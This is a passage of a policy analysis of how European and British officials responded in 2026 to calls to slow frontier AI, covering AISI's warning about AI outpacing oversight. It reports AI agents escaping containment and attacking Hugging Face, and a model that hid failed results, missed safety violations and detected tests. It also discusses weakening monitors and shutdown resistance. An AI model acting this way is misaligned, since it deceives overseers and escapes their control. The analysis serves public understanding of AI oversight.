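Von der Leyen answered Amodei in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September. She said that chief executives of the most advanced companies were telling the EU to slow down on self-improving models and "pace the frontier". She argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about this, governments should be too. She treated their expertise as a reason to believe the warning, while Lescure distrusted it because it came from those leading the race.

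Two Reuters reports give opposite impressions of her position. The article by Loeve and colleagues places her among European policymakers with concerns similar to the critics', and mentions only her claim that EU rules put the bloc in a position to shape global efforts. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), published on the day of the speech, states that she backed calls for a "pause". In the words quoted, she supported slowing down but did not call for a pause.

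Her main reason was hacking. She warned that models in development would allow it "on a level we never thought possible" and would soon reach Europe's adversaries. She also cited AI agents that had escaped the environments built to contain them, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She promised to invite the leading labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, and to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models, verification and early warning. She called the AI Act crucial for putting guardrails in place, and Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her saying that it allowed the EU to "help shape global efforts". She proposed no new legal limit on the pace of development.

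In the speech, von der Leyen also made an economic argument that makes slowing down easier for Europe to accept. She said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented but people across Western Europe learned to use, and she wanted AI in factories, hospitals, farms and energy grids. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

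This was only a partial change of priorities. Earlier in *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) had called kickstarting Europe's economy "our number one priority". She also said Europe needed its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security, and more computing power.

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his sequel, von der Leyen put more weight on building models. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* quotes her as saying that Europe might be behind in frontier models and that "we need to speed up here". She called access to the most advanced models a question of "geopolitical power". Her two positions are compatible, because a slowdown by the leading American developers would give Europe time to catch up. She did not say in either statement whether she would want European developers to slow down as well.

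### The companies

Mistral said in a statement that "some incumbents" were using the moment to consolidate their position and pushing for regulation that would favour them over competitors. It added that the risks had been clear for months. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered Amodei with "Don't pace". On 29 September Mensch told the American broadcaster CNBC that the debate in the United States had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors".

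Mensch thought companies needed systems to contain AI agents, which can do unexpected things when they have many tools. He said Mistral supplied its business customers with systems to monitor their agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *A cover for the negligence* that Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mensch described the American lead as "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to close the gap "very significantly".

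Other companies objected for different reasons. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German startup Black Forest Labs, worried about rules that would use "arbitrary thresholds" to enforce a gap between big labs and new entrants. He thought such rules would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss software company Proton, called the American proposals "totally self-serving" and thought the labs wanted to keep customers dependent on them. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, considered the debate irrelevant to European firms because they first had to catch up.

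Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a French-American company, said it was time to accelerate. His company had been the victim of the attack that Amodei used to justify slowing down, so Delangue was almost certainly aware of the danger. But he also endorsed embedded evaluators. A government could likewise want both faster development and independent inspection.

### European support for slowing

Von der Leyen was the most senior European official to support a slower pace. The same week, King Charles brought AI leaders to Scotland to discuss the risks. Members of the European Parliament gave von der Leyen a mixed response. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that sceptics pointed out that few of the leading developers are in Europe.

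Risto Uuk leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. He welcomed her directness but thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a credible plan for a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. Such a plan would help a developer that halted, because the company would know what evidence officials wanted.

Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, saw the invitation to the labs as a sign that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier AI. She thought Europe didn't have to win the race to build the largest models, but needed enough expertise in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found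 it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the technology industry to loosen its digital rules. He complained that she had been too accommodating to industry, so not all critics of the speech wanted faster development.

### The regulatory-capture objection

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Stated in full, the objection has three premises, although none of the European critics set them all out:

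1. The leading developers gain if everyone slows down.
2. Their safety warnings are therefore a pretext.
3. Companies that are behind should therefore not slow down.

A shared slowdown preserves the leading company's advantage, while a lone one reduces it. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of a European one. If both stop for three months, the lead is still nine months, but if only the American company stops, it shrinks to six. Amodei acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

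But the gain depends on which companies have to slow down. A limit on only the most capable models would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while Mistral caught up. European firms would lose if the limit also covered companies just behind the frontier, as Brooks feared, or if only large companies could afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, raised the cost problem in his reply to the sequel, arguing that companies with "armies of lawyers" would end up writing the rules.

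Kersting complained that a few large companies would decide what was dangerous, choose the inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. The objection is strongest on the choice of inspectors. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but a public regulator sends those officials, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluators. Their right to publish unfavourable findings gives them some independence, but thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs had not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and a government that shared Kersting's worry could go further and appoint the inspectors itself.

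Even if a leading developer stands to gain from its warnings about AI, that does not show they are a pretext. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warnings about fire, but the warnings can still be true. A government still has good reason to discount what the developer tells it and look for evidence from people with less to gain.

Some of that evidence existed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a fact that did not depend on Amodei's aims for Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic shortly before the essay appeared, had given much the same diagnosis and had less reason than Amodei to protect the company's lead. Mistral itself said the risks had been clear for months. Mensch's charge of negligence also implies a real danger, because careless companies are a safety problem only if their products can do harm.

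Mensch could answer that poor containment caused the trouble, so his competitors should contain their agents better instead of slowing everyone down. This disagreement is more serious than the one about motives. Amodei's case depends on capabilities improving faster than companies can learn to contain them. If containment can keep up, Mensch's remedy is enough and costs much less. Neither man's commercial interests settle the question. If self-interest discredited an argument, it would also discredit Mistral's, since the company was raising money to catch up and offered the kind of monitoring Mensch recommended.

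The delay Amodei announced in November is some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic loses part of its lead if it delays a model and its rivals don't. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replied that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready to resume. But Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real, though outsiders can't tell how much of its lead Anthropic lost.

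Whether a company should slow down depends on what its own models can do, so Mistral could have reason to slow down even if Amodei's warning were a pretext. If Mistral found that its next model could help an attacker shut down a power grid, Anthropic's motives would be irrelevant. Equally, Amodei could be sincere and right about the most capable models while a weaker European model posed little danger. That possibility is the best defence of Abbou's advice to followers, but it becomes weaker as European companies catch up. If Mensch is right that Mistral's next models will nearly close the gap, they will also come closer to the dangers Amodei described.

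### A follower that stops on its own

In September, European officials were answering foreign leaders who wanted other companies to slow down. Mistral was already behind, and if it halted, it would be deciding only for itself. The table shows which of the September arguments would still apply in that case.

| Argument in September | Who made it | Would it apply to a European follower that halts alone? |
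|---|---|---|
| Leaders want to protect their position | Lescure, Mistral | No. A follower would fall further behind |
| Companies want to choose their own inspectors and escape competition law | Kersting | Mostly not. A lone halt needs no waiver, but officials would still want an independent check |
| Europe needs digital sovereignty and has to catch up | German digital ministry, Abbou | Yes, and more strongly, because Europe would lose progress of its own |
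| Careless rivals are the problem | Mensch | Only partly. The company would have to explain why its own precautions were not enough |
| Governments should listen when developers warn of danger | Von der Leyen | Yes, in favour of the halt |

Lescure's remark is therefore a poor guide to how Paris would respond. He might still oppose a halt by Mistral for economic reasons, but he would need a different argument. The German ministry's statement was more restrained but is a better guide, because concern about sovereignty applies to any loss of European capability, whoever causes it.

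Amodei's essay made a general argument about the pace of AI, which officials could answer without examining any particular model. A company that halted could instead show them a test result, and they would then have to assess the danger before deciding what the halt would cost. If the company offered only a general warning, they could more easily treat the halt as they had treated the essay.

Mensch has publicly told investors and customers that Mistral is closing the gap and won't slow down, so halting would be embarrassing and expensive for him. Officials would therefore find it harder to dismiss his reasons as marketing, although they might still suspect him of hiding a commercial or technical failure.

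## British policy on frontier AI from 2024 to December 2026

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Britain had no law on frontier models, although Labour had promised one before it won the 2024 election. Over the next three months ministers spoke about AI's dangers with growing urgency but did not introduce the promised law. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point".

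### The law Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The plan was much narrower than the EU's AI Act because it left out the many companies that only sell or use AI products. But it covered the development of models as well as their use, so it could have applied to models still in training, which the AI Act mostly does not cover.

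The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, was more cautious, saying only that ministers would "seek to establish" suitable legislation. By December 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill. The LabourList article, written from inside the party, blamed the delay on "competing priorities".

Campaigners gave another explanation. That month more than 100 parliamentarians called for stricter rules in a campaign by Control AI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that they urged Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against strict regulation. Control AI's head, Andrea Miotti, also accused AI companies of lobbying governments to delay regulation. All of these explanations could be true, since a bill that annoyed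 Washington and the industry would be easy to put off.

By then the government had adopted a different position, that AI was already regulated. The science and technology department told the campaigners that its existing framework could keep up with the technology. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI's findings would inform the work of existing expert regulators, according to Westminster Brief.

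This approach works fairly well for AI products. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the financial regulator already supervises the bank and understands lending. The approach works badly for a frontier model that only its developer has used, because the model is not yet in use in any field that a regulator supervises.

Narayan's answer to a parliamentary question in December 2025 illustrates the gap. He wrote that many experts took the possible loss of control over advanced AI seriously and that it deserved close attention, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said AISI's role was to gather evidence so that the government would understand the risk. He was right that a law needs evidence, but the government had not decided what it would do if the evidence was alarming.

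Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to struggle to balance his domestic priorities with a more hostile international environment. Some commentators wanted him to return to the manifesto's commitment to legislate. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argued that the case for the law had rested on hypothetical capabilities in 2024 but no longer did. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the Chancellor's warning that banks should prepare for a major security event.

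Ritchie's example supports rules for the model itself, because the same model could be used against a bank, a hospital or a power company, and no single sector regulator could deal with all of them. The example leaves open whether a law should require testing, restrict access or forbid release, and the manifesto specified none of these.

### Parliament and the government in the autumn of 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face cast doubt on the government's reliance on voluntary promises. In September, a parliamentary committee asked ministers whether those promises were still enough or whether ministers were considering new legal requirements. It also asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents, and how confident the government was that developers tested their models thoroughly enough before release.

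That month, Burnham acknowledged that AI carried risks, after researchers had warned of catastrophe. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to him and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asking for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", but said he did not want to ban innovation. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to the concerns by saying that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world. That may well be true, but funding doesn't give the institute the right to inspect a model or stop its release.

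Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on superintelligence that went further than the manifesto. More than 70 parliamentarians signed a letter on the subject, but the government refused to back the bill. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, was set for 13 November. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support, because the government controls most of the time in the Commons.

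Supporters of a ban on superintelligence start from the claim that nobody could control it. A July opinion piece in PoliticsHome argued that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would resist being shut down and would copy and improve itself, so no country could own it and use it as a weapon. If that is right, the usual argument for racing fails, because the country that built it first would gain nothing.

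A British ban faces two serious difficulties. The first is that most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are American, so a ban in Britain alone could move work out of London without stopping it elsewhere. The LabourList article responded to this problem by calling for Britain to lead negotiations on an international prohibition. The second is deciding when a model in training is close enough to superintelligence for the ban to apply. A limit on computing power would be easy to check but could miss a model trained by a more efficient method, while a limit based on abilities would depend on tests that may come too late.

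The article also proposed making AISI the regulator, because it already had the technical staff. As regulator, AISI would have a right to information that it now has to ask for. But developers might volunteer less to a body that could punish them, and AISI's relationships with American companies were already under strain. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, October 2026) said the institute kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

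Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill in September, but for different reasons. It wanted to protect equality, privacy and people's right to a remedy when an AI system harms them. Its concerns included AI that entrenches discrimination, one of the harms the government had excluded from AISI's focus in 2025. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November.

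The committee's bill would help a person whom an automated system wrongly refused housing or benefits. It would do little to stop a laboratory from losing control of an unreleased model, which Sobel's bill was meant to prevent. Ministers who said they favoured "an AI bill" could mean laws with almost nothing in common. A law covering both subjects would also take longer to write, which may be a reason to deal with the most powerful models separately, as Labour originally planned.

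The government also rejected a "kill switch", a means of shutting down dangerous AI in an emergency. Supporters of the idea included Jonathan Berry, a former Conservative AI minister, who in 2025 called for binding international rules requiring off switches in the most powerful models, and for "tripwires" to show when a model had become too capable. A switch would be useful only while the developer or the authorities controlled the computers running the model, so it would be little help against a model that had copied itself elsewhere. But rejecting it left the decision to stop a model with its developer.

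The government relied instead on Britain's ability to bring people together. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in mid-September. The meeting gave the subject prestige but did not commit ministers to anything, because the King has to stay out of party politics and cannot set policy.

In his speech on cyber defence on 12 October, Narayan told developers who could not control a system's risks, "do not release the system". This was close to what the companies had promised in Seoul in 2024, and it meant that a serving minister had endorsed one kind of halt. But the instruction covered only release and had no legal force. A developer could follow it and still train the model further, or use the model internally to build the next one.

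### AISI's letter of 29 November

Seven weeks later, internal use became the main subject of AISI's warning to Burnham. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) set out the institute's view on 29 November. Burnham asked de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's research director, to publish the letter, and it appeared the following day.

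They were worried about recursive self-improvement, which had also alarmed Amodei. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains how it could begin. AI agents already wrote code, ran experiments and repaired the software researchers used. If that work produced a more capable model, the new model could do more of the research, and so on. People still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, so the process was not yet fully automatic.

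The danger begins before AI development is fully automated. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, the company has to use other AI systems to check the work. A fault that those systems miss can affect the next generation of models. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI development could accelerate "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

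The letter drew on AISI's research and figures from the leading developers. The table gives the main measurements, as Faisal and the business site Inc. Russia reported them.

| Measurement | Result | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research tasks in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own figure; no task was fully autonomous model development |
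| AI agents' work per OpenAI researcher per day | Almost six eight-hour days, up from about half a day at the start of the year | Measures the amount of work, not its value |
| Price of OpenAI agents' work in September, at the rates customers pay | About twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares | Depends on OpenAI's prices |
| Known safety violations that GPT-6.2 Astra missed when it reviewed records of AI behaviour | 19% of records; 51% when it could also see the model's written reasoning | A test, not a measure of performance in daily use |
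| Test runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being examined | 85% | It might behave differently when it did not suspect a test |

The first three rows show that AI is doing much more work in these companies, but not how much faster their models are improving as a result. A researcher who runs twelve times as many agents won't necessarily make twelve times as many discoveries, since many of the agents may be repeating failed experiments. Nobody outside the companies had audited the figures.

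AISI's findings on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are more worrying, because AISI doesn't sell AI and the findings bear directly on oversight. The model also hid failed results from reviewers. A company that relied on such a model to check other models could miss many problems, and giving the model more information might make this worse. Given the 85% figure, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

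De Zoete and Burnikell reported "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail, but it gives a company good reason to be careful when deciding whether to build a more powerful model.

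They were "highly uncertain", but their main conclusion was that AI's capabilities "could" advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They thought AI research might speed up considerably as early as 2027, but did not know when or by how much. A shortage of computing power or training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The primer also allows for a slowdown.

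De Zoete and Burnikell also described the problem of internal use, which Narayan's message about release does not address. Developers increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn about a dangerous ability long after the company had begun to rely on it. AISI's testing before release would come too late to prevent this, unless developers gave the institute access to models at the internal stage.

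### Burnham's statement and the four guardrails

Burnham presented the warning on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up mainly of the chairs of other House of Commons committees and questions the prime minister several times a year. He read out AISI's conclusion, including its uncertainty. AISI's directors had been unsure about the speed of change, but Burnham was firmer in his own description. He told the MPs that AI had reached a tipping point beyond which it could cause significant harm, WSOC-TV reported. He added that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to alarm people.

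He also cited events in Britain, where a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, to take services offline the week before. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not established who they were. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* noted that he gave no breakdown of these reports, so it is hard to tell how serious they were.

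The DWP attack is evidence that people can misuse AI, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will soon improve itself without human control. AISI's research is somewhat relevant to both. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. In a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second. If AI research makes models improve faster still, attackers will benefit as well as defenders.

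10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails on which Burnham wants international agreement:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
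4. **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail is the most demanding, because AISI had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to guarantee it. Taken literally, it would forbid companies to build a more capable model until they had solved that problem. But Burnham did not ask for a pause, and Downing Street gave no test of whether people had enough control over a model. The second half of the guardrail is more practical, since a company can show that it has working monitors and can stop a system that misbehaves, at least under the conditions it has tested.

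Transparency and independent checks are closer to Amodei's embedded evaluators, and both would be easier to write into law. A government could require developers to report any model's escape from its test environment within a fixed time, and could give inspectors the right to see internal models. Burnham asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but he did not ask for either power.

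He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Its job is both to "unlock the opportunities" of AI and to manage the risks, so the people responsible for safety will discuss it alongside growth. The committee could help if several departments needed to act quickly, because the prime minister can settle a dispute between, for example, a business minister who wants a product released and a security minister who thinks it is dangerous. It could equally make safety only one of several competing interests.

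### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. He accepted that the world couldn't wait that long, so AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

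According to Inc. Russia, the standards will be voluntary and will cover monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. A common standard would make it easier for outsiders to check whether a developer had kept to its own risk limits. If it set actual limits and didn't only advise on procedure, it could also provide something like the shared thresholds that governments failed to produce in Paris.

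The G20 has an advantage over a meeting of Europeans because its members include the United States and China. That membership is also the main obstacle, because the group works by consensus and President Donald Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV. American objections could block the compact or reduce it to language that requires nothing of developers. Even a strong text would probably be a political promise, and each country could decide whether to pass a law.

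Britain's AI institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, and Burnham promised to share its expertise with other countries. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Robert Booth of the Guardian thought Burnham would try to make Britain a go-between, as Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had been for the American and Soviet leaders in the 1960s. Britain could play that role only if both sides wanted an agreement.

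### What is binding and what is voluntary

Burnham's statement promised legislation on cyber security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the rules for essential services such as energy and health, extend them to data centres and companies that manage IT systems, and require the organisations covered to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As Downing Street describes it, the bill would not set rules for when a frontier developer must stop training or withhold a model. It also did not clearly cover government services such as the DWP's, so ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

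The table separates the measures that could affect a frontier developer by their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, enforced by sector regulators | Binding | Depends mainly on how people use its products; no general duty to test a model before release |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government bill, not yet law | Would apply to data centres, but not to decisions about training or release |
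| AISI testing and the Seoul commitments | Voluntary | The developer grants access and sets its own risk limits |
| Narayan's "do not release the system" | A minister's request | No penalty for ignoring it |
| AISI's new standards | Voluntary, in preparation | Common expectations on monitoring, transparency and risk |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for November 2027 | Depends on what the G20 agrees and how countries carry it out |
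| Labour's law on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, not introduced | Would create binding duties |

Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. He wanted documented standards before companies put systems into use, because they had not shown that they would act responsibly without regulation. Such a condition would give AISI leverage, but an American developer might respond by keeping its best models out of Britain, which had recently lost access to such models.

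The threat of withdrawal is weaker for Google DeepMind, which has its main research base in London and can't easily move its staff. A British law could therefore cover an important part of frontier research, even if most models came from elsewhere. It might also anger the US government, because the lab's owner is American. Ministers haven't publicly weighed these costs against the benefits, so it is unclear whether they have rejected the promised law or are still putting it off.

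### How much changed after 2025

The tone changed considerably in less than two years. In the February 2025 Munich speech in which he renamed AISI, technology secretary Peter Kyle said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". His examples were mostly of criminals and hostile states using AI as a tool. Burnham later made human control of AI the central principle of his policy and planned to build Britain's G20 presidency around it.

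But Kyle's position was less one-sided than that phrase suggests. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". Burnham still expects AI to improve healthcare and create jobs. Both men argued that Britain needs to manage the risks to enjoy the benefits. Burnham changed how much weight the government gave to a danger it had been studying all along.

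The Financial Times, quoted by The Week, called the week of Burnham's statement a "significant shift" for a prime minister to whom AI had seemed "largely peripheral" when he took office. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since July. Tom Ough of UnHerd gave him some credit for changing his mind but thought it reflected poorly on him that it had taken so long. Burnham's position changed quickly after a cyberattack and a letter, and it could change again, particularly if the economy worsened or the expected harm didn't appear.

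Funding is better evidence of a lasting change than a speech. Downing Street said the autumn Budget had added £500 million for cyber defence, protecting public services and testing frontier AI, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Much of this will go to protecting Britain from AI attacks, whoever develops the models. But the extra funding for AISI will pay for the staff who would examine a developer's claim that its model was too dangerous.

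The 2025 policy on competitiveness also survived. Ough argued that Britain could gain influence by building on models that anyone can download and by greatly expanding its data centres. His proposal appeals to a government that also wants to slow the most dangerous kind of progress, because a country with no AI industry has little say over how others develop AI. Burnham has not said what he would do if the two aims conflicted and a British-based lab had to give up some of its lead to keep a model under control.

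## How the British government would receive a halt by Google DeepMind

If Google DeepMind delayed the release of a dangerous model, the British government would probably support it. Ministers would be less comfortable with a long pause in training. If the lab gave up frontier work altogether, they would probably try to reverse the decision or find another supplier. These are inferences, because no minister has said how the government would respond to a halt. The lab's American owner would decide whether to end one.

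### Who could decide a halt

Burnham spoke on 28 November to Demis Hassabis, whom 10 Downing Street now calls Google DeepMind's "Chair". Hassabis can explain the lab's research to the prime minister and argue for caution inside the company. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's head, oversees its Gemini models and reports to Sundar Pichai at Alphabet, so Burnham would probably have to persuade both of them too.

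Hassabis has not always been able to get Google to do what he wants. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by the AI commentator Zvi, describes how Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. According to Zvi, Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. This is a critic's account, but it gives ministers a reason not to treat Hassabis's views as company policy.

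Alphabet also has to answer to shareholders. Its shares fell about 5% on the day it announced the change of leadership, Nolan reported. Jeff Dean, whose departure as Google's chief scientist became public the same day, said working outside a public company would let his new venture make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said Google would keep people overseeing the use of AI to build better AI because it was concerned about losing control. He therefore accepts the danger, but a halt would conflict with the priority he has set for the lab.

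Google DeepMind has its main research base in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. Ownership matters more in a halt than where the researchers work, because Alphabet could stop or restart work in London without asking the British government. In October a report in The Indian Express described Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", which is correct only if a developer's home is the country of its owner.

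### When Google's own rules require it to stop

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless Google adds protections. Some concern misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others concern models that greatly speed up AI research or can do it without people. This version added lower "tracked" levels. One of them covers models stealthy enough that Google can't rule out that they would seriously undermine human control.

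The table shows when a model that reaches one of these levels must wait for Google to judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

| Next step | Level concerns misuse | Level concerns AI research or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Release outside Google | Must wait | Must wait |
| High-risk internal use | Need not wait | Must wait |
| Further development | Need not wait | Need not wait |

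The framework could therefore require Google to delay a release, but it would not require a pause in training just because safeguards were inadequate. Development does depend on Google protecting the model's weights well enough against theft. Google can meet this condition by matching the security that other companies apply to similar models, so it is unlikely to stop training on these grounds if its competitors continue.

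Google's test for releasing a model also depends on its competitors. When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider what other public models can do. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company did the same, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

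Google has accepted stricter rules elsewhere. Its Seoul promise and the EU's Code of Practice, which Google signed, both cover development as well as release.

A model reaches one of the critical levels when it has already sped up AI progress "substantially" compared with the historical rate. Kavukcuoglu came close to describing this in November, when he credited self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. In the remarks Mathur reported, he didn't say that Gemini had reached the level. If it had, Google would need a detailed safety argument before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but the framework would still allow Google to continue training.

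The framework leaves these decisions to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't name a person or committee. If a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google would "aim to share relevant information" with the appropriate government authorities. Google doesn't promise to include Britain, so ministers might learn the reason for a halt from Washington or the press.

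### Hassabis on pausing

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies around the world were willing to join. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with all the mental abilities of a person. Chang's condition was demanding because it included Chinese companies.

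That month Hassabis also discussed how shortages of memory chips and a decline in open research were holding AI back. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* quoted him as saying it "may be a good thing that it's not as fast". But he was welcoming a delay that nobody had chosen, which is easier than deciding to slow down.

In July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary". The industry would mostly fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States.

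Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He gave the interview from London but wanted Washington to have the power to screen models. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the tests showed a model was dangerous. The objection is largely fair, because Hassabis mentions a slowdown only briefly in his essay and doesn't say what would trigger one.

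Hassabis replied to Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, the day it appeared. He wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", as The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reported, and mentioned his own proposal for a standards body. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned to form such a body themselves by early 2027.

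None of these statements commits the lab to stopping alone. A common explanation, Fortune (2026) reported in July, is that a company slowing down by itself risks losing ground to less cautious competitors. Hassabis has never publicly offered to halt alone, so if Google DeepMind did, ministers could reasonably suspect that it had found a specific and serious problem.

A shared slowdown would be easier for Britain to endorse, because Google DeepMind wouldn't fall behind its main competitors. But if the slowdown followed Hassabis's plan, an American body would coordinate it and Britain would have little say in when it started or ended.

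### What Britain would stand to lose

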